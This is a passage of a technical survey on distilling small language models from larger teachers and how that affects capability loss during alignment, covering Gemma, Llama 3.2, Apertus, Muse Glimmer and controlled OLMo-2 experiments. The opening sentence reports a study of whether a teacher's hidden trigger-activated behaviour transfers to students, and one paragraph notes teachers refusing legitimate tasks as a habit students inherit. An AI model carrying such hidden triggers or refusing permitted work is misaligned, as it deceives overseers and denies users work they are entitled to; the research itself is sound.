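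Unrelated text may also transfer ability. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up some of their teachers' benchmark behavior from number sequences alone. They mostly failed to pick up a rare refusal that only a secret trigger would set off, unless they trained on the teacher's token probabilities. If benchmark behavior can spread this way, the teacher may have contributed to a student's score even on subjects absent from the teacher's text.

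## Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and later small models: distillation at two stages of training

Zephyr and Orca 2 learned from larger models after pretraining. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 did so during pretraining as well, by matching the larger models' token probabilities. People call all four distilled, but a teacher used in pretraining can make the base model more capable, while one used in alignment can affect how much of that capability the model keeps. Capability cost measures only the second effect, so a model that starts out stronger can finish ahead of its rivals even if it loses just as much capability in alignment as they do.

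### Which stages used a teacher

Google describes its small open models in *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Meta describes its recipes in the announcement *Llama 3.2* (2024) and in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which covers a newer model for home computers. The table also includes Apertus v1.1, a family of very small models with published training data, from *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026). Merging means averaging the parameters of several trained versions of a model.

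| Model | Pretraining signal | Source of SFT responses | On-policy distillation | RLHF or DPO | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Teacher's token probabilities | Mostly a larger model | Yes | RLHF | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Next token in the text | Mostly a larger model | Yes | RLHF | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, after pruning | Partly synthetic, writer not named | Not mentioned | DPO | Not mentioned |
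| Gemma 3, all sizes | Teacher's token probabilities | Large aligned teacher, details not given | Probably | RL, partly from human feedback | Yes, during RL |
| Apertus v1.1 | Mostly Apertus 8B's token probabilities | Same SFT recipe as Apertus 8B | Not mentioned | DPO | Tested, not adopted |
| Gemma 4 | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
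| Muse Glimmer 30B | Muse Spark's token probabilities | Synthetic and human | Yes, before RL | RL, including RLHF | Base model only |

Gemma 2 27B is the only one of these models whose developers say they pretrained it without a teacher. No developer published scores for the same model aligned both with and without a teacher.

Gemma 2's alignment was partly distilled and partly direct. Its SFT data combined synthetic and human-written examples, but a larger teacher model wrote most of the responses. Google used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, without the original answers. The teacher also gave feedback on the student's own text. RLHF followed, with a reward model about ten times larger than the model being trained, so a large model influenced this stage too. Finally, Google averaged models from different runs and stages. Averaging might itself limit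 forgetting, so distillation might not be the only reason for any loss of capability being small.

### What token probabilities did for Gemma 2

Google's reason for distilling in pretraining was that small models had been improving mainly through longer training, with shrinking returns. According to *Gemma 2*, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the previous best by 1 or 2%. Google wanted each token to teach the student more, so it replaced the usual target with the teacher's probabilities:

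$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=-\sum_{z}q(z\mid c)\,\log p(z\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, and $z$ runs over every possible next token. The teacher's probability for $z$ is $q$, and the student's is $p$. Ordinary next-token prediction uses the same formula with $q$ set to 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others.

Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on the stove". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "stove" as the last word. A teacher might give "stove" 60%, "hob" 15% and "counter" 10%, so the student also learns which other words could have come next. Minimizing the distillation loss amounts to minimizing forward KL, as with SFT on a teacher's text.

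Google trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once by distillation from a 7B teacher. The average score over three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with distillation. A second experiment with the same teacher measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Distillation lowered it from 23 to 21 for a 200-million-parameter model, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion.

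A difference of 7.4 points is large, though Google doesn't name the three benchmarks. Both 2B models were trained on the same number of tokens, but distillation used more compute because the teacher also had to process the text. The extra compute can be modest. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2, as reproduced by NVIDIA, lists 86,000 GPU hours for computing the teachers' probabilities and 830,000 for training the students.

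*Gemma 2* also treats gains over the previous generation as confirmation that distillation works. Gemma 2 2B scored 52.2 on MMLU after training on 2 trillion tokens, while Gemma 1 2B scored 42.3 after 3 trillion. This is much weaker evidence than the 2B experiment because the newer model also had a different architecture.

All of these comparisons are between base models. If a distilled base model started 7.4 points ahead of another and both lost 3 points during alignment, the distilled model would still finish 7.4 points ahead. To find out whether the distilled model would also lose less, researchers would need to align both in a controlled experiment.

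### The 27B model as a partial control

Gemma 2 27B learned from ordinary text in pretraining, and Google describes one alignment recipe for the whole family. If pretraining distillation were what protects a model during alignment, we might expect the 27B model to do worse than the other two. Google published base and aligned scores for all three sizes on MMLU and on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs:

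| Model | Distilled in pretraining? | MMLU | Change | MBPP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Yes | 52.2 → 56.1 | +3.9 | 30.2 → 36.6 | +6.4 |
| 9B | Yes | 71.3 → 72.3 | +1.0 | 52.4 → 59.2 | +6.8 |
| 27B | No | 75.2 → 76.2 | +1.0 | 62.6 → 67.4 | +4.8 |

Every score rose, and the 27B model gained as much on MMLU as the 9B model. A model can therefore score higher on these tests after alignment without having been distilled in pretraining.

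The 27B model is only a partial control because it is three times the size of the 9B model. It also seems to have been the 9B model's teacher, since Google refers to its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". A 2B model may need distillation during pretraining to keep its capabilities through alignment, even if a larger model doesn't. Ruling that out would require aligning a 2B model that Google had pretrained without distillation. We also can't use the 27B model to measure the effect of distillation during alignment, because all three sizes went through it.

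The rise in MMLU may not reflect new knowledge. Google conjectures that aligned models are better at understanding formatted questions, whereas base models are sensitive to how a question is laid out. Another measurement in *Gemma 2* makes this plausible. When Google varied the formatting and scoring of MMLU in 12 ways, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for the 2B model, 0.9 for the 9B and 1.0 for the 27B. A one-point gain at the two larger sizes is about the same size as the typical effect of a change in format. But Google doesn't give separate figures for base and aligned versions, so this doesn't test the conjecture directly. A direct test would give both versions all 12 formats and check whether the gap closes when each gets its best one.

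Formatting is less likely to explain all of the MBPP gain, because the model has to write a working program. The teacher's responses may have included a lot of code, which could have taught the students something about programming or just made it easier for them to use what they already knew.

Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model, had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across the 12 variations, more than twice Zephyr's measured loss of about 3 points on MMLU. The leaderboard used the same prompts for both models, so the loss is real for those prompts, but a different format could have made it larger or turned it into a gain.

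*Gemma 3 Technical Report* probably lists some of Gemma 2's base scores as aligned scores by mistake. It gives the aligned 9B model 71.3 on MMLU, which is the base model's score in the earlier report. In the same table, all three aligned Gemma 2 models have exactly their earlier base scores on the programming test HumanEval. Anyone who used that table would conclude that alignment had not changed these scores.

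### Llama 3.2

Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a process called pruning. To recover the performance lost in pruning, Meta continued pretraining the smaller models with token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. The students therefore started with some of the 8B teacher's parameters and also learned from its predictions.

Meta aligned the Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models in several rounds, each consisting of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best) and DPO. Meta says it used synthetic data but doesn't say which model wrote it. Much of the alignment was direct if the small models wrote their own candidate responses, but it was distilled if Llama 3.1 405B wrote them. The models could therefore belong on either side of the comparison, even though Meta used distillation in pretraining.

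The model card gives scores for the base and aligned versions of each model, and includes Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. Only two tests, MMLU and ARC's harder science questions, appear under the same name in both tables.

| Model | MMLU | Change | ARC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 → 49.3 | +17.1 | 32.8 → 59.4 | +26.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 → 63.4 | +5.4 | 69.1 → 78.6 | +9.5 |
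| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 → 69.4 | +2.7 | 79.7 → 83.4 | +3.7 |

All three models improved, and the smallest improved most. Bai and colleagues found the opposite in 2022, with RLHF hurting small models and helping large ones. However, Meta's smallest model had the most room to improve, since random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores about 25%.

A gain of 17 points could be new knowledge. LLaMA-7B gained almost 12 points on MMLU when Zheng and colleagues trained it on ChatGPT conversations. Some of the change may also come from differences in evaluation. On MMLU, both versions were given five worked examples, but the tables label the metric differently. On ARC, the base models were given 25 examples and the aligned models were given none.

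Llama 3.1 8B has roughly the same role in this comparison as Google's 27B model, because Meta mentions pruning and using teachers' probabilities only for the 1B and 3B models. Meta aligned all three with similar recipes. The 8B model also gained after alignment, so here too such a gain doesn't depend on distillation in pretraining.

Llama 3.2's model card doesn't include the scores needed to tell whether alignment made the models worse at mathematics or reading comprehension. Meta reports SQuAD and DROP, reading tests related to those on which InstructGPT lost points, only for the base models. It reports GSM8K only for the aligned models, where the 1B model scored 44.4 and the 3B model 77.7.

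### Gemma 3

Google distilled every size of Gemma 3 (2025) in pretraining, including the 27B. Storing a probability for each of 262,000 possible tokens at every position would take a lot of space, so Google sampled 256 tokens per position, favouring those to which the teacher assigned higher probabilities, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

Alignment then used both distillation from a large aligned model and reinforcement learning. The rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, from running the model's code and from checking its answers to maths problems. As with Gemma 2, alignment was partly distilled and partly direct.

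The 27B models of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 offer a second comparison between ordinary and distilled pretraining. Gemma 3's base model scored higher than Gemma 2's on MMLU (78.6 against 75.2) and TriviaQA (85.5 against 83.8), but lower on HellaSwag (85.6 against 86.4) and HumanEval (48.8 against 51.2). Google also added images and more languages to Gemma 3's training data, which may have used some of the model's capacity. The comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the large gain in the 2B experiment.

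Most of Gemma 3's base and aligned scores come from different test settings. On MMLU, the aligned models scored lower than their base versions by 1.5 points at 4B, 2.6 at 12B and 1.7 at 27B, but Google gave the base models five worked examples and the aligned models none. On ECLeKTic, which tests whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another, the 27B model fell from 24.4 to 16.7 and the 4B model from 11.0 to 4.6. The base models had two examples on that test, so the lower scores on both tests may not reflect lost capability.

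The settings match on the two programming tests. Google also reports both versions' scores side by side on RULER and MRCR, which test whether a model can use information spread through a long input. The lengths are in tokens.

| Test | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 46.0 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 73.0 | 65.6 → 74.4 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 → 71.3 | 45.7 → 85.4 | 48.8 → 87.8 |
| RULER, 32,000 | 67.1 → 61.4 | 90.6 → 80.3 | 85.9 → 91.1 |
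| RULER, 128,000 | 51.7 → 46.8 | 80.7 → 57.1 | 72.9 → 66.0 |
| MRCR, 32,000 | 44.7 → 49.8 | 59.8 → 53.7 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| MRCR, 128,000 | 40.6 → 44.6 | 56.9 → 49.8 | 60.0 → 59.3 |

Programming improved a lot, which isn't surprising after reinforcement learning on working code, but the 12B model got worse on all four long-input tests. It dropped 23.6 points on RULER at 128,000 tokens, a test on which all three sizes got worse. Google doesn't comment on these drops. One possible cause is that most alignment examples were much shorter than the inputs in these tests.

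The base 12B model beat the base 27B model on RULER, which suggests that something besides ability affects these scores. Still, they are the clearest evidence in any of the developers' reports that a model trained with a teacher at both stages can get worse at something during alignment. The decline was found only because Google tested a skill that most developers leave out of their before-and-after comparisons.

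*Gemma 3 Technical Report* also compares teachers of different sizes. It reports that a smaller teacher was better in short training runs, which fits the usual advice for distilling small models, but that a larger teacher was better in longer runs. Google suspects that a weaker teacher acts as a regularizer, discouraging the student from fitting its data too closely, and that this helps only in short runs. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the smallest students did worse with a large teacher, but they used just 7,500 maths problems, so their result may also depend on the amount of training. However, their students learned from written solutions rather than token probabilities.

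### The small open models of 2026

Developers have kept distilling in pretraining, but their newer reports are less useful for measuring capability cost.

Apertus v1.1 has the clearest recipe. Panferov and colleagues saved Apertus 8B's 256 highest token probabilities at each position in 1.7 trillion tokens of text. They then trained models with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to match those probabilities, with a 10% weight on ordinary next-token prediction. The whole family took about 12% of the compute used to pretrain the 8B model. For alignment, they reused the 8B model's SFT recipe, changing only the learning rate, and then ran a simplified form of DPO.

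Like the 8B model, the students handled many languages well but were weak at mathematics and at following instructions. Distillation may not explain the similarity, because the students also shared the teacher's SFT recipe and some of its pretraining text.

Panferov and colleagues publish scores for both base and aligned models, but their main tables use different tests. The aligned models' ARC scores come from a multilingual version of the test, so they can't be compared directly with the base models' scores. The 4B model scores 61.2 before alignment and 33.2 after it, and the 8B model, which had no teacher of this kind, shows a similar gap, with scores of 71.7 and 36.8.

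Gemma 4, which has versions from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, is harder to classify. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes both pretraining and alignment as similar to Gemma 3's, which would imply distillation at both stages, but never mentions it. The report gives scores only for the aligned models. Google highlights that the smallest model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, but the smaller model writes out its reasoning before answering and Gemma 3 27B doesn't. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a teacher.

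Muse Glimmer, from October 2026, has 30 billion parameters, about as many as the largest Gemma 4 model, but Meta designed it to run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta used a teacher model, Muse Spark, at nearly every stage of training. The student learned to match Muse Spark's token probabilities for the first 95% of pretraining and to predict the actual text for the last 5%. Meta made this switch to correct a bias caused by keeping only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens.

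Meta then added synthetic reasoning traces and worked solutions during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated body of text. This makes a comparison of scores before and after alignment harder to interpret. If a base model has already been trained on worked solutions, its score already includes part of what a teacher model might have added during alignment. Alignment will then appear to add less capability, or remove more, than it would for a base model trained only on ordinary text.

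For alignment, Meta collected successful examples of the teacher, Muse Spark, using tools and solving problems. It removed any that revealed the teacher's identity, and it excluded responses in which the teacher refused a legitimate task from its safety data. Revealing the teacher's identity and refusing legitimate tasks are two of the habits that students can pick up from teachers.

Meta then applied on-policy distillation, followed by reinforcement learning. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the on-policy step consistently gave better results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. This is the closest any of these developers comes to comparing a teacher with direct training, but Meta gives no figures. Even the model without this step had presumably learned from Muse Spark in pretraining and SFT. Meta's main results table also covers only the aligned model.

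### Which effects we can credit to a teacher

The 2B experiment is good evidence that learning from token probabilities makes a small base model more capable. That probably explains part of the reputation of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. People usually compare aligned models with one another and seldom look up the base scores, so they can easily assume that a model that finishes with more knowledge than its rivals lost less during alignment.

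The results for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B make it hard to attribute the gains after alignment to pretraining distillation. Those gains could still come from distillation during alignment, better understanding of the question format, reinforcement learning or merging. The developers changed all of these together, so the models' scores don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps. Google DeepMind has released Gemma 4 in both base and aligned versions, so anyone can give both the same questions and prompts and count the correct answers gained and lost after alignment. Researchers could also align the base model themselves, once with a teacher and once without, and compare how much capability each version loses. But both versions would inherit whatever the base model had learned from a teacher in pretraining, so the result might not hold for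 a base model trained from scratch.

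## Controlled experiments that distil before aligning

Developers' reports don't show whether a base model that learned from a teacher loses less capability when it is later aligned. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained copies of one small model with and without a teacher late in pretraining, then gave every copy the same alignment training. The copies that had learned from a teacher mostly lost less on MMLU and on trivia. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that distilling a model first makes it harder to align, so developers should align a larger model and then distil it. The two experiments measure different things, and both results probably hold less widely than the papers' titles suggest.

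### A teacher in mid-training

He and colleagues used the 1B model of OLMo-2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI that comes with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The student had already learned from 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 60 billion more, a mix of web text, Wikipedia, scientific papers, maths and instructions. One copy only predicted the next token. The others also matched the token probabilities of a teacher, which was the 1B, 7B or 13B Instruct version of OLMo-2:

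$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, set to 0.5 in the main comparisons. Some runs used forward KL and others used reverse KL.

With the 7B teacher and forward KL, the student scored higher than it did without a teacher on GSM8K (57.8 against 40.4) and MMLU (49.5 against 43.6), but lower on factual recall, the average of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA (29.0 against 30.3). Its recall score before mid-training was 27.2, so the teacher slowed the learning of new facts but didn't cause a net loss of old ones. He and colleagues varied the teacher's size, the direction of KL and $\alpha$, and no combination beat plain next-token prediction on recall.

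The result was different when He and colleagues trained 1B students from scratch on 100 billion tokens of the same mix. A moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and recall. The teachers also did not lack factual knowledge. The 7B teacher scored 75.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 52.5 for the student at the start of mid-training.

### Why the student learned facts more slowly

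He and colleagues' explanation depends on how confident the teacher is about each token, which they measure by the entropy of its prediction:

$$H=-\sum_{z}q(z)\log q(z)$$

where $q(z)$ is the teacher's probability for token $z$. Suppose the text is "12 × 4 =" and a teacher gives "48" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17. If the text is "The bridge was designed by" and the teacher gives four names 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39.

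The OLMo-2 teachers had much lower entropy on maths and instruction data than on ordinary prose. Within every kind of text, they were right more often where their entropy was low. The facts the student still had to learn were mostly those on which the teacher's entropy was high. By the end of pretraining, the student could produce the first token of the answer for 67% of the facts in the fifth where the 7B teacher's entropy was lowest, but only 5% in the fifth where it was highest.

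An unsure teacher weakens the lesson in the text. If the student gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, next-token prediction pushes that token's score up with a strength of $1-p$. Adding forward KL changes the strength to

$$(1-\alpha)(1-p)+\alpha(q-p)$$

where $q$ is now the teacher's probability for the correct token. (This leaves out the temperature scaling that He and colleagues also applied.) Take a fact to which the student gives 0.05. Next-token prediction pushes with a strength of 0.95. With $\alpha=0.5$, a teacher that gives the fact 0.9 hardly changes this (0.90), but a teacher that gives it 0.1 cuts the push to 0.50. If the student's probability rises above the teacher's, the second term turns negative and pulls it back down. He and colleagues measured a push of about half the usual strength on the facts where the teacher was least sure.

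They therefore tried Switch Distillation. In each batch, the student learns from the teacher by reverse KL on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and from the text alone on the other 80%. With the 7B teacher, GSM8K rose to 69.7 and MMLU to 51.6, while factual recall was 29.3, a point below the copy trained without a teacher. Distilling on a random 20% of tokens instead lowered the reasoning average by 6.5 points. The method averages the two groups of tokens separately, which gives each distilled token four times the weight of an ordinary one. Weighting all tokens equally lowered reasoning by 5.4 points and raised recall by about 1.

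### What each copy lost in alignment

Every copy then went through OLMo-2's usual sequence of SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning in which a checker scores the answers. No copy was distilled further during this sequence. The table shows each copy's scores before and after, with the net change in brackets. The last column averages the scores on the study's other five multiple-choice tests, which cover science, common sense, exam questions and a harder version of MMLU.

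| Mid-training | MMLU | Factual recall | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 43.6 → 32.3 (−11.3) | 30.3 → 27.5 (−2.8) | 40.8 → 41.0 (+0.2) |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 49.5 → 42.2 (−7.3) | 29.0 → 27.4 (−1.6) | 46.5 → 45.1 (−1.4) |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 51.6 → 48.1 (−3.5) | 29.3 → 28.2 (−1.1) | 48.8 → 47.2 (−1.6) |
| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 47.5 → 36.1 (−11.4) | 29.0 → 28.4 (−0.6) | 43.0 → 43.3 (+0.3) |
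| Switch, 13B teacher | 48.5 → 43.1 (−5.4) | 29.3 → 28.9 (−0.4) | 46.1 → 44.8 (−1.3) |

On MMLU, the copies that learned from the 7B teacher lost much less than the copy with no teacher, and the Switch Distillation copy lost the least. But forward KL from the 13B teacher did not reduce the loss, so having a teacher is evidently not enough. Reverse KL followed the same pattern, with a loss of 3.9 points after the 7B teacher and 10.2 after the 13B.

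The five other tests show the opposite. The copy with no teacher held steady, while three of the four distilled copies in the table lost more than a point. Those three had started 5 to 8 points higher, so they had more to lose, and they still finished well ahead. Scores on DROP, the reading test, also rose by 2.9 points without a teacher and fell by 3.5 with forward KL from the 7B teacher. Without the MMLU results, we would probably conclude that distillation makes a model stronger and slightly more prone to losing capability.

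He and colleagues also report MMLU after each stage, which shows where the big losses happened.

| Mid-training | Before | SFT | DPO | First RL round | Second RL round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 43.6 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 49.5 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 51.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 47.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 |

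Through SFT and DPO, the copy with no teacher lost 2.5 points and the distilled copies lost between 0.3 and 1.6. Most of the fall came in the first round of reinforcement learning, when the copy with no teacher lost 10 points on MMLU and gained 17 on GSM8K. In the same round, that copy's average on the other five multiple-choice tests rose by a point, although a large loss of knowledge should have lowered scores on similar tests too. Reinforcement learning may have changed how the model responds to MMLU's questions more than what it knows. He and colleagues don't examine this possibility, which would be worth checking before citing the 11-point loss as forgotten knowledge.

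The factual recall scores are easier to interpret. Mid-training without a teacher raised recall from 27.2 to 30.3, and alignment lowered it to 27.5, erasing about nine-tenths of the gain. The copy trained with forward KL from the 7B teacher rose from 27.2 to 29.0 and fell to 27.4, losing nearly the same share of a smaller gain. It may have lost fewer points only because it had fewer recently learned facts to forget. This doesn't explain the results for the other distilled copies. Switch Distillation with the 7B teacher kept about half of its gain, and both copies with the 13B teacher kept more than two-thirds. However, these differences are only a point or so, and the scores come from a single model family. He and colleagues repeated the mid-training comparison with Hugging Face's 360M SmolLM2 model and saw the same trade-off between reasoning and recall, but they didn't align those students.

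The recall losses would probably have been larger under OLMo-2's standard settings. Because He and colleagues found that SFT caused the worst forgetting of facts, they lowered its learning rate for every copy, which slightly weakened reasoning.

### Teachers that were already aligned

All the teachers in this experiment were Instruct models, which had already been aligned. A student trained to match their probabilities over 60 billion tokens picks up some of their way of answering before its own alignment starts. SFT and DPO may then need to change the student less, and so do less damage to its capabilities. In that case the benefit would come from spreading alignment over a longer period, and distilling from a base model might not protect capabilities at all.

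The distilled copies kept more of their ability without ending up less aligned, as measured by IFEval. On that test of following instructions, the copy with no teacher finished at 62.1, forward KL with the 7B teacher at 64.7 and Switch Distillation at 69.5. The study didn't measure human preference or safety. He and colleagues say they didn't test the effect of the teachers' own post-training. They did confirm that base teachers are also surer about maths than about prose, so the explanation for slow factual learning doesn't depend on the teachers being aligned, though the distilled copies' smaller losses of ability afterwards still might.

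Alignment training can also make a model a better teacher. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) distilled 1B students from the base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model. The reinforcement-trained teacher produced the best student on maths, programming and general tests, even though developers usually pick the base version as a pretraining teacher.

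An experiment at the Chinese company Baidu did use a base model as teacher, and the trade-off was reversed. In *Let the Data Decide*, Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) continued pretraining a 24B model with 4.5 billion parameters active per token. They trained one copy to predict the next token in 100 billion tokens of text, and the other only on the probabilities of DeepSeek V3.1 Base.

| Test | Before | Next-token prediction | Distillation |
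|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths, one attempt) | 3.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 39.0 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| GSM8K | 68.3 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 |

Here the teacher helped slightly with trivia and hardly at all with hard maths. Part of the problem was the number of alternatives the student had to match. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position, instead of 256, the distilled student scored 9.2 on MATH-500. Their best policy used plain text for maths and code and the teacher for everything else, which is nearly the reverse of Switch Distillation. Using the teacher's entropy to choose between the two methods at each token, as He and colleagues do, did not consistently match the better method used alone.

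The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results. Yuan and colleagues' student had already been through three rounds of pruning and distillation, so it may have had little left to learn from this kind of teacher. Their teacher also had no alignment training, whereas the OLMo-2 teachers had been trained on problems in much the same format as the tests. Whatever the cause, the finding that distillation favours reasoning over facts doesn't hold for every teacher and student. Yuan and colleagues tested only base models, so their results don't show how much capability either copy would lose during alignment.

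### More varied answers and weaker copying

Goyal and colleagues found two other effects of distillation in pretraining that could influence alignment. The first is that a distilled model produces more varied answers. They trained 1B models on 125 billion tokens, with and without Llama 3.1 8B as teacher. On GSM8K, the distilled model did slightly worse with one attempt per problem, but with 16 attempts it solved 28% of the problems at least once, compared with 23% for the other model.

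Goyal and colleagues attribute the greater variety in the distilled model's answers to the teacher's probabilities, which cover several plausible continuations where the text has only one. They also report that this variety persisted after further training on reasoning data. More varied answers should help reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

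The second effect is that distilled models are worse at copying from the prompt. To test this fairly, the researchers trained an 8B teacher on a trillion tokens and then trained 1B students on the same text. The distilled student still did better on most ordinary tests, but it did worse at finding a detail in a long passage and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. When the right continuation is a word from earlier in the text, the text already gives the perfect target, and an imperfect teacher can only add error. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation improved prediction about equally at every position in a 2,048-token input, so the benefit did not generally shrink as the amount of earlier text grew. But few tokens depend on copying, so an average over all tokens could easily miss a problem with it.

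To reduce the damage, Goyal and colleagues switched the teacher off for the 15% of tokens where it was most confident, almost the opposite of He and colleagues' rule. This recovered part of the lost performance on both copying tasks. When He and colleagues tried it in mid-training with the 7B teacher, the model scored 52.5 on GSM8K, below the 57.8 it reached with ordinary forward KL. The two rules serve different purposes, and no method has been tested for developers who want both better maths and reliable copying.

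Weak copying is a capability loss that occurs before alignment begins. Comparing base and aligned scores would not reveal it, because the base model already has the weakness.

### The argument for aligning first

When developers distil a small model and then align it with RLHF or DPO, the distilled model becomes the reference model. Cha and Cho argue that alignment can't bring back a useful behavior that distillation has made very rare. They call this the low-recall trap, where recall means how much of the true range of behavior a model covers.

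If a model almost never produces the desired behavior, the reward model has very few examples of it to reward during on-policy training. Even when the behavior does appear, the penalty for diverging from the reference model makes it harder for training to make the behavior common.

Their first test is a toy problem with points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight clusters. A broad model has six components with which to cover them, and a distilled model has three or four. The goal of alignment is to produce points in one chosen cluster, and the reward falls with distance from its center. Cha and Cho compared two orders of training, always ending with a model of three or four components:

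- Distil the broad model, then align the small one.
- Align the broad model, then distil it.

The experiments used 20 random seeds with PPO, DPO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO. Aligning first gave higher rewards and put more of the points in the target cluster in nearly every setting, and in most settings the results also varied less between seeds. Longer training didn't fix the results of distilling first. With a strong KL penalty, models distilled first sometimes covered more of the eight clusters overall, but missed the target cluster when they did.

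The second test used SmolLM2 models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7B model as the true distribution and had it write 10 million texts, all beginning with the word "The". They trained a 360M model on these texts as the broad model. They then trained a 135M model, the distilled one, on text sampled from the 360M model at a temperature of 0.95, which makes likely words slightly more likely and rare ones rarer. The reward was based on a text's probability under another 135M model, distilled from the same 360M model at a temperature of 0.8.

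With PPO, aligning the 360M model before distilling it produced a better 135M model than distilling first did, on reward, closeness to the target and coverage of the original distribution. With DPO, aligning first again gave better reward and closeness to the target, but distilling first gave slightly better coverage. These results are averages over three seeds.

### Does the DPO gradient vanish?

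Cha and Cho also argue mathematically that DPO should fail after distillation. If the reference model gives the better response a very low probability, they argue, the gradient for that pair is close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the examples most important to its training. Their argument holds only late in training and with a strong penalty.

Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the log of how much more likely the model in training finds the better response than the worse one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the reference model. Apart from a constant factor of $\beta$, the size of the DPO gradient for the pair is

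$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Suppose distillation has left $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ at −10, so that the reference finds the worse response about 22,000 times as likely. Cha and Cho put $\Delta_\theta$ near zero and get a tiny gradient. But training starts with the model equal to its reference, so $\Delta_\theta$ is also −10, the difference is zero and the gradient factor is 0.5, the same as for any other pair. It shrinks as the model improves:

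| Stage | $\Delta_\theta$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.7$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway to ranking them equally | −5 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Both responses equally likely | 0 | 0.27 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr, the model still gets more than half of the original signal when the two responses are tied. At $\beta=1$ the signal almost disappears long before then, so training stalls while the model still strongly favours the worse response. Cha and Cho used 0.7 in their language experiments, which is high enough to make stalling a real danger. They identified a problem with strong penalties on badly ranked pairs. A developer can reduce it by lowering $\beta$, but the model may then drift further from its earlier skills.

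Their argument about PPO needs a similar correction. They note that the KL penalty grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero, but a distilled model's probabilities are small, not zero. Under the formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective, a response that is a million times less likely than an ordinary one in the reference model becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$, which is 1.4 at $\beta=0.1$ and 9.7 at $\beta=0.7$. Rewards in the language experiment could not exceed about 8.5, so training there could not have made such a rare behavior as likely as an ordinary one, but it could have with a weaker penalty.

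Sampling is the harder obstacle. In the DPO runs, the model wrote 128 responses in each of 2,000 rounds, or 256,000 in all. A behavior that occurs in one of every million responses would have had less than a one-in-four chance of appearing at all, unless training made it more common.

### What the SmolLM2 test can support

The language experiment doesn't really test rare behaviors. Cha and Cho built the target by sampling the 360M model at a low temperature, which keeps its most typical text and discards the unusual. The models were therefore learning the kind of text most likely to survive distillation, whereas the theory is about recovering something that distillation has nearly erased.

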